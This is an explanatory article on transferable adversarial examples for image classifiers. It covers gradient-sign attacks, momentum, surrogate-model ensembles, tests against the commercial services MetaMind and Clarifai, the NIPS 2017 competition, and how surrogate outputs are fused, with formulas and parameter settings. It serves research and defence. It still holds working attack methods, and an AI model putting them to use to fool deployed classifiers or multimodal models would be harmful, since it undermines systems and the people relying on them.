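# Adversarial examples crafted against ensembles of surrogate models

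## Adversarial examples and attacks on models the attacker cannot see

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misreads it while people still see the original content. The attacker normally computes the alteration using the internals of a model they have full access to, called the surrogate. The altered image often also fools other models, including ones whose internals the attacker has never had. This is called transfer, and the unseen model is called the victim. Transfer succeeds far more often when one alteration has to fool several surrogates at once, which gives reason to doubt that many models together are safer than one.

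### What a classifier computes

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a long list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and produces one raw score for each class it can name. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Cross-entropy loss, $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, measures how badly the model does on an image $x$ whose true class is $y$. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.17; if its probability dropped to 0.1, the loss would be 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The attacker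 uses the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value increases the loss.

The attacker may change an image only within a limit called the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, since otherwise they could replace it with a picture of something else. In most papers, the budget caps how far any single pixel value may move (the $L_\infty$ norm of the perturbation). Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets a value move by up to 16 levels, about 6% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere between 104 and 136. A success rate means little without the budget, because a larger budget makes the attack easier. Experiments on transfer conventionally use 16/255, which is fairly generous. In the best-known illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow,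 Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a perturbation about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record changed a network's answer on a photograph of a panda. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses 4/255 as its default in untargeted tests because it is harder for the attacker.

### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

An attacker with full access (a white-box attack) has the victim's architecture and weights and can compute $\nabla_x J$ on the victim directly. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs, read the outputs, such as a full list of class scores or a single label, and adjust the next input accordingly. Fees, rate limits and the risk of raising suspicion limit the number of queries. An attacker with no access gets no feedback from the victim and has to craft the example on a surrogate before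 sending it. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 published attacks by assumptions of this kind. Their example of the no-access case is a malware author who has to get past a classifier without being able to query it, and they consider this the most challenging setting. The literature uses "black-box" for both query access and no access, so readers need to check which one a given result assumes. Some attacks combine the two approaches by computing on surrogates and sending a few queries to the victim.

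Transfer also depends on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, such as labelling a dog as a similar breed. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 models for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that untargeted examples transfer at significantly higher rates than targeted ones.

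The usual measure is the attack success rate. For a set $A$ of adversarial examples and a victim $f$, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, give the untargeted version as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x_i^{adv} \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

which is simply the share of examples the victim gets wrong. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f(x_i^{adv}) = y^*$, where $y^*$ is the chosen class. The less obvious choice is what goes into $A$. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a fooling rate that counts only examples which already fool the surrogate. Other researchers count every example they made. Unless they first drop images that the victim misreads anyway, they also credit the attack with mistakes it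 did not cause.

### One step, many steps, and momentum

The simplest way to compute a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from a linear model. Suppose a model's score is the dot product $w^\top x$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$, and if no element of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every element by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score then grows by $\epsilon m n$. The cap on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the effect grows with the number of pixels, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to move. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same trick to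 work, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

This takes one gradient computation, but the gradient describes the loss only near the original image. After a step of size $\epsilon$, the linear approximation it gives may no longer be accurate.

The iterated form (I-FGSM) takes $T$ smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

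$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\right)\right\}$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, and clipping moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. A common setting, used in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, is ten steps of 1.6/255 within a budget of 16/255.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running memory of earlier gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps an accumulated direction $g$, starting from zero, and steps along its sign:

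$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\left\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\right\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

With $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ the result cannot leave the budget, so no clipping is necessary. Gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step, so the method divides each one by its $L_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values) to put them on one scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient $g$ carries over to the next step. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to the iterated attack. Dong and colleagues got the best transfer at around $\mu = 1$, where $g$ is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. For a targeted attack, all three methods replace $y$ with $y^*$ and subtract the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for the chosen class.

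### Why a better fit can transfer worse

The iterated attack succeeds much more often than the single-step attack on the surrogate, but it often does worse on other models. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent at 16/255, with ten steps for the two iterative methods. Inception, ResNet and VGG are families of image classifier.

| Attack | Dong and colleagues: on the surrogate, Inception v3 | Same examples on Inception v4 | Wang and colleagues: on the surrogate, ResNet-50 | Same examples on VGG-16 |
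|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 99.6 | 36.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 57.9 |

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported this pattern and suggested, without testing it, that iterative methods overfit the surrogate's particular parameters. Dong and colleagues extended the idea, arguing that making an adversarial example is like training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and transfer as performance on new data. Two classifiers have similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image, so an attack that greedily follows one model's gradient can end in a small region that only that model misclassifies. FGSM doesn't go far enough to reach such a region, so it underfits. Momentum steadies the attack's path. In their comparison, successive perturbations pointed in much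 more similar directions with MI-FGSM than with I-FGSM, which should make it easier for the attack to get past these regions.

At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that FGSM usually makes a larger total perturbation. It moves practically every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, whereas ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ reach that limit only where the gradient keeps the same sign all ten times. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, varied the step size and the number of steps separately, with ResNet-50 as surrogate. Raising either one improved transfer, and transfer correlated strongly with the overall ($L_2$) size of the perturbation. Given enough steps, I-FGSM overtook FGSM. As they point out, this could not happen if size alone determined transfer. But their result is also hard to reconcile with the simple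 view that more steps mean more overfitting. Dong and colleagues found that I-FGSM's transfer fell as they went from one step to ten, but their algorithm divides $\epsilon$ by the number of steps, so more steps also meant smaller ones. They mention larger perturbations as a possible reason why momentum helps.

In Kurakin and colleagues' results, the gap between attacks also depended on which examples they counted. When they counted only examples that had fooled the source model, FGSM's transfer rate between pairs of Inception models was 10 to 21 percentage points higher than the basic iterated attack's. When they counted every example, the gap was 1 to 10 points. FGSM fails on roughly a third of images even on its source model, and excluding those failures probably leaves it with easier images.

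So some overfitting to a single surrogate is likely, but the usual comparison of one step with ten overstates it. Researchers still disagree about how many steps to run. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* runs attacks without momentum for 200 steps but limits momentum attacks to ten, because more steps make the momentum attacks worse. Suya and colleagues prefer to compare attacks by running time, which lets faster methods take more steps and reach higher success. Targeted attacks need more steps, and Wang and colleagues allow them 300. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also arrived at 300 steps in tests on six commercial multimodal models (language models that also take images as input), where mean targeted success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to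 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400.

### The early history of transfer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described both adversarial examples and their transfer between networks. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign an image to a chosen class, then tested the perturbed images on other networks to see whether the effect was specific to one training run. In one experiment, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two disjoint halves and trained networks on each. Examples made on a network from the first half caused an error rate of only 5.9% on a network from the second, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by about 40% on average, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the enlarged size still caused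 only 2.7%.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that different models often give the same wrong answer to an adversarial example. They made adversarial examples using a deep digit-recognition network and tested them on a shallow softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, the shallow one gave the same digit as the deep one 84.6% of the time. They attributed this to different models learning similar functions from the same task.

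*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) attacked a system the researchers could not inspect, which neither of the previous two papers did. The researchers trained a substitute, a surrogate built to imitate one particular victim. The victim was a digit classifier that returned only labels. It was hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models automatically on data its customers uploaded. The researchers began with a small set of images, in one version 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They queried the victim for labels and trained a substitute on them. Next they shifted each image slightly in the direction that most affected the substitute's output, added the new images to the set, and queried the victim again. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds turned 100 drawings into 6,400 labelled images. Finally, they ran FGSM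 on the substitute.

The substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the victim. Yet the victim misclassified 78.72% of the examples made on the substitute, and 84.24% when the researchers started from 150 real MNIST images. Both results used a very large perturbation budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times 16/255, though the digits remain legible. In a second test, on traffic signs, examples made on the least accurate of three substitutes transferred at least as well as those made on the others. The attacker needs a surrogate whose decision boundaries lie near the victim's, and overall accuracy is not a reliable measure of that.

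Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), showed that adversarial examples also transfer between types of model, including neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees. With 800 label queries, they got models hosted by Amazon and Google to misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial inputs. However, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was one where customers train a model on their own data, not the ready-made Cloud Vision product, which Google had trained on its own large dataset.

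Training a substitute is also a mixed attack, since it needs query access before any transfer. Dong and colleagues objected that it would take an impractical number of queries for a problem the size of ImageNet. An attacker without queries must use existing models, none of them built to resemble the victim. In a 2017 paper, Liu and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of attacking several of these models together.

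## Attacking four classifiers to fool a fifth

An attacker who crafts one perturbation against several surrogates together (a surrogate ensemble) doesn't have to guess which of them most resembles the victim. Liu, Chen and colleagues hypothesized in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016; conference version 2017) that an image that "remains adversarial for multiple models" is "more likely to transfer to other models as well". A perturbation that fools all the surrogates probably exploits something they share, and an unseen model may share it too. Dong and colleagues compare crafting a perturbation to training a model, with additional surrogates serving as more training data.

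### The test on five ImageNet models

Liu and colleagues used three ResNets of different depths (50, 101 and 152 layers), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They drew 100 ImageNet photographs at random from those that all five models classified correctly. For the targeted attacks, they hand-picked a wrong label for each photograph that was far in meaning from the right one, such as "sea lion" for a pug. They then attacked each model in turn with perturbations computed on the other four.

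To reach a target label $y^*$, they minimised

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(y^*)\right)$$

where $p_i(y^*)$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the target. At each of 100 steps they computed an update for every surrogate, added the four updates together and applied the sum to the image. They set no perturbation budget. Instead they measured the distortion afterwards, as the root mean square change per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale:

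$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{adv} - x_i\right)^2}$$

An attack that follows the later convention of changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 cannot exceed an RMSD of 16. The perturbations in all of Liu and colleagues' main results have an RMSD above 16.

The table compares the four-model ensembles with the best single surrogate against each victim. Higher figures are better for the attacker in the targeted columns, and lower figures are better in the untargeted columns, which show the share of images the victim still classified correctly. All figures are percentages, with the approximate RMSD in brackets.

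| Held-out victim | Targeted, best single surrogate (23) | Targeted, best single surrogate (31) | Targeted, four surrogates (30) | Untargeted, best single surrogate (23) | Untargeted, four surrogates (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 5 | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 2 | 2 | 43 | 13 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 2 | 46 | 17 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 2 | 24 | 19 | 6 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

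Targeted examples made on a single surrogate always produced the chosen label on that surrogate, but at most 4% produced it on the victim in any of the 20 surrogate-victim pairings. With four surrogates, the rate was between 11% and 46%. When the target only had to be among the victim's five most probable labels, the rates were 32% to 88% for ensembles and at most 11% for single surrogates. The single-surrogate examples had the same distortion in both tests, which was lower than that of the ensemble examples.

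The ensemble examples did worse than single-surrogate ones on the models used to make them. They produced the target label on 63% to 99% of images, depending on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues point out that their objective does not directly require any one model to be fooled. If three surrogates give the target a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives it 0.05, the average is 0.725 and the loss is only about 0.32, though the fourth model is not fooled. The ensemble examples transferred far better than single-surrogate ones but fit their surrogates less closely, as one would expect if single-surrogate attacks overfit.

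Untargeted examples transfer fairly well even from one surrogate, so an ensemble improves on them less. The ensemble still cut the held-out model's accuracy to between 0% and 6%, with visibly less distortion. The paper's text mistakenly says that accuracy was at least 12% under every single-surrogate attack, but its table shows 5% for examples made on VGG-16 and tested on GoogLeNet. Against GoogLeNet, VGG-16 alone did as well as all four surrogates together, although it needed a larger perturbation.

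The gain also depended on taking more than one gradient step. When Liu and colleagues took a single step on the ensemble, the held-out model assigned the target label to at most 1% of the targeted examples, no better than with one surrogate. The one-step attack rarely produced the target label even on the models used to compute it. They suspect this is partly because different models' gradients are nearly at right angles, so one step along the average has little effect on any of the models.

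### Checks on the comparison

In the main comparison, the targeted ensemble examples had more distortion than the single-surrogate examples, about 30 against 23. In an appendix, the researchers raised the distortion of the single-surrogate examples to about 31, but the best rate on another model rose only from 4% to 5%, and several pairings got slightly worse, so extra distortion cannot explain the gap. The paper does not test a targeted ensemble attack with less distortion, so its figures of 11% to 46% may not hold at a budget of 16/255.

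For untargeted attacks, the difference in distortion favours the single surrogates, which makes the ensemble's advantage more convincing. But part of any untargeted success comes from simply damaging the image. Random noise with an RMSD of about 24 made the five models misclassify between 14% and 33% of the photographs. Such noise never produced a chosen target label, which is one reason to give the targeted results more weight.

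With only 100 photographs, each percentage point is one image. A measured rate of 11% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 19%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the result from the 1% measured for single surrogates against GoogLeNet, but a difference like that between 43% and 46% is too small to be meaningful.

The choice of models matters more. Three of the five were ResNets, so whenever a ResNet was the victim, the surrogates included the other two. Those three cases had the highest targeted success rates. The similarity between ResNets may well have helped the ensembles, but it was not enough by itself, since examples crafted on a single ResNet almost never made another ResNet predict the target label. The targeted rates for VGG-16 (24%) and GoogLeNet (11%) are a better guide to how the attack would do against a victim of an unfamiliar design. All five models were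 also trained on the same ImageNet photographs, whereas a real victim might have been trained on different data.

Dong and colleagues repeated the untargeted comparison under tighter conditions, with 1,000 images, a fixed perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They held out each of four models in turn and attacked the other three. The table gives success rates (%) on the held-out model for the basic iterated attack and the version with momentum.

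| Held-out victim | I-FGSM, best single surrogate | I-FGSM, three surrogates | MI-FGSM, best single surrogate | MI-FGSM, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 37.8 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 87.9 |
| Inception v4 | 22.8 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 24.7 | 54.4 | 54.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.8 | 43.5 | 50.6 | 69.6 |

Three surrogates added 18 to 38 percentage points even over the best single surrogate for each victim, which an attacker could not have identified in advance. The gain was smaller with momentum, presumably because momentum had already removed some of the overfitting. The models are again related, since three of the four belong to the Inception family. The fourth, ResNet-152, was the hardest to fool.

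Later work found similar results with other models. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, using four surrogates instead of one raised the mean success rate of untargeted attacks on four unseen transformers, a newer type of classifier, from 22.8% to 54.4%. For medical-imaging models, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports 92.3% success on unseen models for an ensemble attack and between 80.5% and 81.4% for the other attacks.

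Later work cast doubt on Liu and colleagues' near-zero targeted rates for single surrogates. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found that simple targeted attacks transfer surprisingly well if they run for long enough, which earlier work had missed because it usually stopped after a few iterations. Liu and colleagues did check that their loss had levelled off after 100 steps, but transfer may still improve after the loss on the surrogate has settled. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) ran 300 iterations and still got much better results from ensembles than from single models.

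Using an ensemble does not guarantee targeted transfer either. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a plain targeted ensemble attack produced the chosen label for fewer than 1% of images on each of the same four transformers. L2T, which computes gradients on many transformed copies of the image, produced it for 41.5% to 93.6% of images with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. How an attacker uses a surrogate can evidently matter more than how many surrogates they have.

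### The test on Clarifai

The five-model test did not show whether the examples would fool a system with different training data. Liu and colleagues therefore sent 400 adversarial images to Clarifai, which sold image recognition as an online service. They knew nothing about its models or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Unlike Papernot and colleagues in their attack on MetaMind, they did not query the service to build a substitute model. They used 100 targeted and 100 untargeted examples from VGG-16, and the same number of each from the ensemble without ResNet-152.

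Most of the untargeted examples fooled Clarifai, whether they came from the ensemble or from VGG-16. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content for 76% of the targeted examples from the ensemble and 57% of those from VGG-16. It gave labels close to the intended target for 18% of the ensemble examples and 2% of the VGG-16 ones. Its labels for a pug image targeted at "sea lion" included "sea seal" and "ocean", and its labels for a rose hip image targeted at "stupa" included "Buddha" and "temple".

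Because the two sets of labels did not match, the researchers judged by eye which labels were unrelated or close, a measure they describe as subjective. The service returned several labels per image, some as vague as "art" or "design", so the judgments may have been generous. The ensemble images were also more distorted (about 31 against 24), and this time the researchers did not include a control at equal distortion. Some of the gap between 76% and 57% may therefore be ordinary image damage. The gap between 18% and 2% is harder to explain that way, because extra distortion had done little to help single surrogates reach a target in the five-model test. This is decent evidence that ensemble examples can move a commercial system's answer toward a chosen target as well as make it wrong, though for fewer than one image in five.

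### The NIPS 2017 competition

Liu and colleagues chose both the attacks and the victims. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that separated the two roles, held at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams submitted programs to the organiser, Google Brain, without access to their opponents' entries. In the final round, the organisers ran 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks on 5,000 unpublished images and passed the results to 107 defences. For each batch of 100 images, they randomly chose a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16/255 and allowed 500 seconds. An attack's score was the share of its attempts that succeeded, averaged over all the defences.

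Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks with their momentum method. Their untargeted entry attacked eight models at once, four of them trained on adversarial examples to make them more resistant, and scored 78.2%. The organisers' best baseline, FGSM, scored 34.6%. Sangxia Huang came second with 77.7%, also using an ensemble. The fourth-placed team, which scored 76.9%, trained a neural network to produce perturbations that fooled eight classifiers. All four attack teams whose methods the competition report describes used several surrogates. This shows that strong competitors believed in ensembles, but it doesn't isolate how much ensembles helped, because the entries also differed from the baselines in other ways.

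Results also varied widely around the averages. The winning untargeted attack succeeded only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best. The winning defence classified 95.3% of adversarial images correctly on average, but only 11.8% of those from the attack that was most effective against it.

The winning score of 40.2% in the targeted track probably does not confirm Liu and colleagues' results. The winners saw no transfer of targeted examples during development, so they attacked a few widely used public models directly, and much of their score presumably came from defences built on those models. Huang, who came second, also concluded that his targeted attack did not transfer well. Every targeted entry faced at least one defence that it never caused to output the chosen label. Smaller budgets may partly explain the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. The victims were also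 harder to fool, since many had been designed to resist attack.

One entrant's tests also suggest that adding surrogates can make an attack less effective. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth in the defence track, made untargeted examples on different sets of models and tried them on Inception v4, an ordinarily trained model that was in none of the sets. Examples made on Inception v3 alone fooled it 42.5% of the time, and examples made on seven ordinarily trained models fooled it 80.6% of the time. A mixed set of nine models, four of them adversarially trained, did worse than the seven, at 62.5%, and those four alone reached only 21.9%.

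## Combining surrogates by logits, probabilities or losses

An attacker with several surrogates needs a single number to optimise, so they must merge the models' outputs. Researchers call this merging fusion. A classifier computes logits, then probabilities, then a loss, and the attacker can average at any of these stages. Liu and colleagues averaged probabilities. Dong and colleagues proposed averaging logits instead, and compared it with averaging probabilities and averaging losses.

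Take a targeted attack on $K$ surrogates. Surrogate $k$ has logits $l_k$, probabilities $p_k$ and a weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to 1. Most attackers set every weight to $1/K$, though some methods, such as the one Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, describe, recompute them at each step. The attacker lowers one of these objectives:

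$$J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_k(y^*)$$

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y^*)$$

$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log \bar p(y^*), \qquad \bar p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k\Big)$$

If all the surrogates give the same probabilities, the three objectives are equal. They differ only in how they handle disagreement.

### How hard each surrogate is pushed

By the chain rule, the direction that lowers the objective is a sum with one term per surrogate:

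$$-\nabla_x J = \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial l_k}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} u_k, \qquad u_k = -\frac{\partial J}{\partial l_k}$$

The matrix $\partial l_k / \partial x$ depends only on the surrogate and the image, so the choice of fusion affects only $u_k$, the push on that surrogate's logits. To find it, write $\log p_k(y^*)$ as $l_k(y^*) - \log \sum_j e^{l_k(j)}$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $\mathbf{1}_{y^*} - p_k$, where $\mathbf{1}_{y^*}$ is a vector with 1 for the target class and 0 for the rest. The three pushes are then

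$$u_k^{\text{loss}} = w_k\left(\mathbf{1}_{y^*} - p_k\right)$$

$$u_k^{\text{prob}} = \frac{w_k\, p_k(y^*)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(y^*)}\left(\mathbf{1}_{y^*} - p_k\right)$$

$$u_k^{\text{logit}} = w_k\left(\mathbf{1}_{y^*} - \bar p\right)$$

Under loss fusion, each surrogate's influence on the perturbation depends on its own error, so the models furthest from predicting the target class have the most influence. Probability fusion multiplies that error by the surrogate's share of the total probability that all surrogates assign to the target, which favours models that already assign it more probability. Logit fusion computes one error from the averaged logits and applies it to every surrogate.

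Suppose there are two classes and two equally weighted surrogates, A and B. A gives the target class a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.01. With two classes, only the logit margin matters, which is the target's logit minus the other class's logit. The margin is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ for A and $\log(0.01/0.99) = -4.60$ for B. The table shows how fast each objective falls as each margin rises.

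| Fusion | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |
| Probabilities | (0.45 / 0.455) × 0.1 = 0.099 | (0.005 / 0.455) × 0.99 = 0.011 |
| Logits | 0.5 × 0.768 = 0.384 | 0.5 × 0.768 = 0.384 |

For logit fusion, the average margin is −1.20, giving a target probability of 0.232 and an error of 0.768. Sign-based attacks discard the gradient's overall size, so the ratio between the two models' weights matters more than their size. Loss fusion gives B ten times the weight of A, whereas probability fusion gives A nine times the weight of B, even though B is the model that does not yet predict the attacker's target.

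This helps to explain why Liu and colleagues' targeted examples often failed on the models used to make them. Under probability fusion, a surrogate that gives the target almost no probability also contributes almost no gradient. Once the other surrogates are confident, raising that surrogate's probability also does little to improve the objective. In Liu and colleagues' results, VGG-16 gave the target label on 97% to 99% of images whenever it was among the surrogates, but GoogLeNet did so on only 63% to 77%. We would expect this if the attack made quick progress on the easier model and then put little weight on the harder one.

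The formula is probably only part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues added together separate updates from Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by a running average of its recent size. This rescaling may have amplified small gradients.

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class, so the pushes keep the same sizes but reverse direction. In targeted attacks, loss fusion favours the surrogates that are not yet fooled, but here probability fusion does. If 0.9 and 0.01 are now A's and B's probabilities for the true class, B is already fooled and A is not. Loss fusion still pushes B ten times as hard as A, while probability fusion concentrates on A, where the attacker needs progress.

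### Logit scale and saturation

Multiplying all of a model's logits by three changes its confidence but not its predicted class, yet it can greatly change the result of logit fusion. If A's logits triple in the example above, its margin rises from 2.20 to 6.59, and the average margin of A and B becomes 1.00. The fused model now gives the target a probability of 0.73, so it looks fooled, while B still gives the target 0.01. A's logits also respond three times as strongly to each change in the image, which triples A's contribution to the gradient relative to B's. A surrogate with large logits can therefore dominate the attack even when all surrogates have equal weights.

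Loss fusion is less prone to this problem in a targeted attack. A's logits are just as steep, but its error shrinks to 0.001, so almost all of the combined gradient comes from B. It is unclear how often the problem matters in practice, because Dong and colleagues did not vary the scale of the models' logits.

Cross-entropy saturates: it gives very little gradient once a model is confident in the target, even if a larger margin on the surrogate would help the example transfer. With loss fusion, each surrogate saturates separately. With logit fusion, all of them saturate together once the average is confident, including any that still reject the target. With probability fusion, a surrogate's gradient also fades when it gives the target almost no probability.

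Dividing the logits by a constant before softmax delays saturation. At a margin of 6.59, the error is 0.0014. Dividing the logits by 5 lowers the target probability to 0.79, so the push on the original margin is 0.21/5, or 0.042, about 30 times larger. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tested this on targeted attacks with three equally weighted surrogates and a held-out victim of a different design. Attacks using plain cross-entropy transferred poorly. Dividing the logits by 5 improved transfer significantly, as did a margin-based version of the loss. These tests concern saturation in general and do not show whether one surrogate was dominating the others.

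Another remedy is to drop softmax. The logit attack, one of the targeted methods in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, maximises the target's logit. Logit fusion and loss fusion then become the same objective, $-\sum_k w_k\, l_k(y^*)$. Its gradient with respect to each surrogate's target logit has constant size $w_k$, so it never saturates, but the objective is still sensitive to the scale of the logits.

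### Which fusion transfers best

Dong and colleagues obtained the three-surrogate success rates given earlier for their held-out test by fusing logits. They repeated the test by fusing probabilities and losses instead, again weighting the surrogates equally. The table gives success rates (%) on the held-out model for the two iterative attacks.

| Held-out victim | I-FGSM, logits | I-FGSM, probabilities | I-FGSM, losses | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, probabilities | MI-FGSM, losses |
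|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.1 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 50.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 43.5 | 41.0 | 40.1 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Logit fusion did best in all eight comparisons and also in the four with single-step FGSM. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from 1.3 to 9.0 percentage points. With 1,000 images, some of the smaller leads could be due to chance, but twelve wins out of twelve are hard to attribute to chance, even though the tests share images and models. When ResNet-152 was the victim, all three surrogates came from the Inception family, and the leads were among the smallest. This makes sense if similar surrogates give similar outputs, because the fusion methods then have less disagreement to handle differently.

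Using several surrogates mattered more than how they were combined. With either iterative attack, even the weakest fusion method beat the best single surrogate by at least 10 points on every victim model.

Logit fusion was nearly always best on the surrogates themselves. The paper also states that it was consistently best there, but when ResNet-152 was the victim, probability fusion did slightly better on the surrogates with both iterative attacks (99.9% against 99.6%, and 99.8% against 99.6%). Loss fusion had the lowest success on the surrogates in all twelve comparisons, as one might expect if it keeps raising the loss of models that are already fooled.

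Dong and colleagues argue that averaging logits retains more detail because logits preserve the logarithmic relationships between probabilities. Lowering one model's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 barely changes an average of probabilities, but it shifts that model's two-class logit margin by 4.6.

The formulas suggest a further reason. Softmax of the averaged logits is the same as multiplying the surrogates' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the products to add up to 1. The objective can therefore be written as

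$$J_{\text{logit}} = J_{\text{loss}} + \log \sum_i \prod_k p_k(i)^{w_k}$$

The second term is zero when the surrogates agree exactly and negative otherwise. An untargeted attacker raises $J$, so logit fusion favors perturbations that make the surrogates agree on a wrong answer. A mistake that several models share seems more likely to recur on an unseen model.

In a targeted attack, the extra term can work against the attacker. Suppose surrogates A and B each give the target class a probability of 0.3, but A gives 0.69 to a second class and 0.01 to a third, while B does the reverse. The products of their probabilities for the second and third classes are so small that the fused model gives the target 0.64, although neither surrogate chooses it. No published comparison isolates this effect, but it is a reason not to assume that Dong and colleagues' untargeted ranking also holds for targeted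 attacks.

The few later tests fit that distinction. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, attacked four surrogates with untargeted MI-FGSM at 16/255 and measured mean success on four other models, two of them transformers. Logit fusion reached 82.3%, and the other two fusions reached 72.4% and 73.5%. Logit fusion's lead is larger here than in Dong and colleagues' momentum results, and the victims include less familiar designs. Attacking the surrogates one after another, without fusing them, did better still, at 85.2%. Giving each surrogate its own random transformation of the image raised logit fusion to 86.5%, and shuffling the order of the models raised the sequential attack to 87.8%. So logit fusion may be the best of the three fusions but not the best way to use several surrogates.

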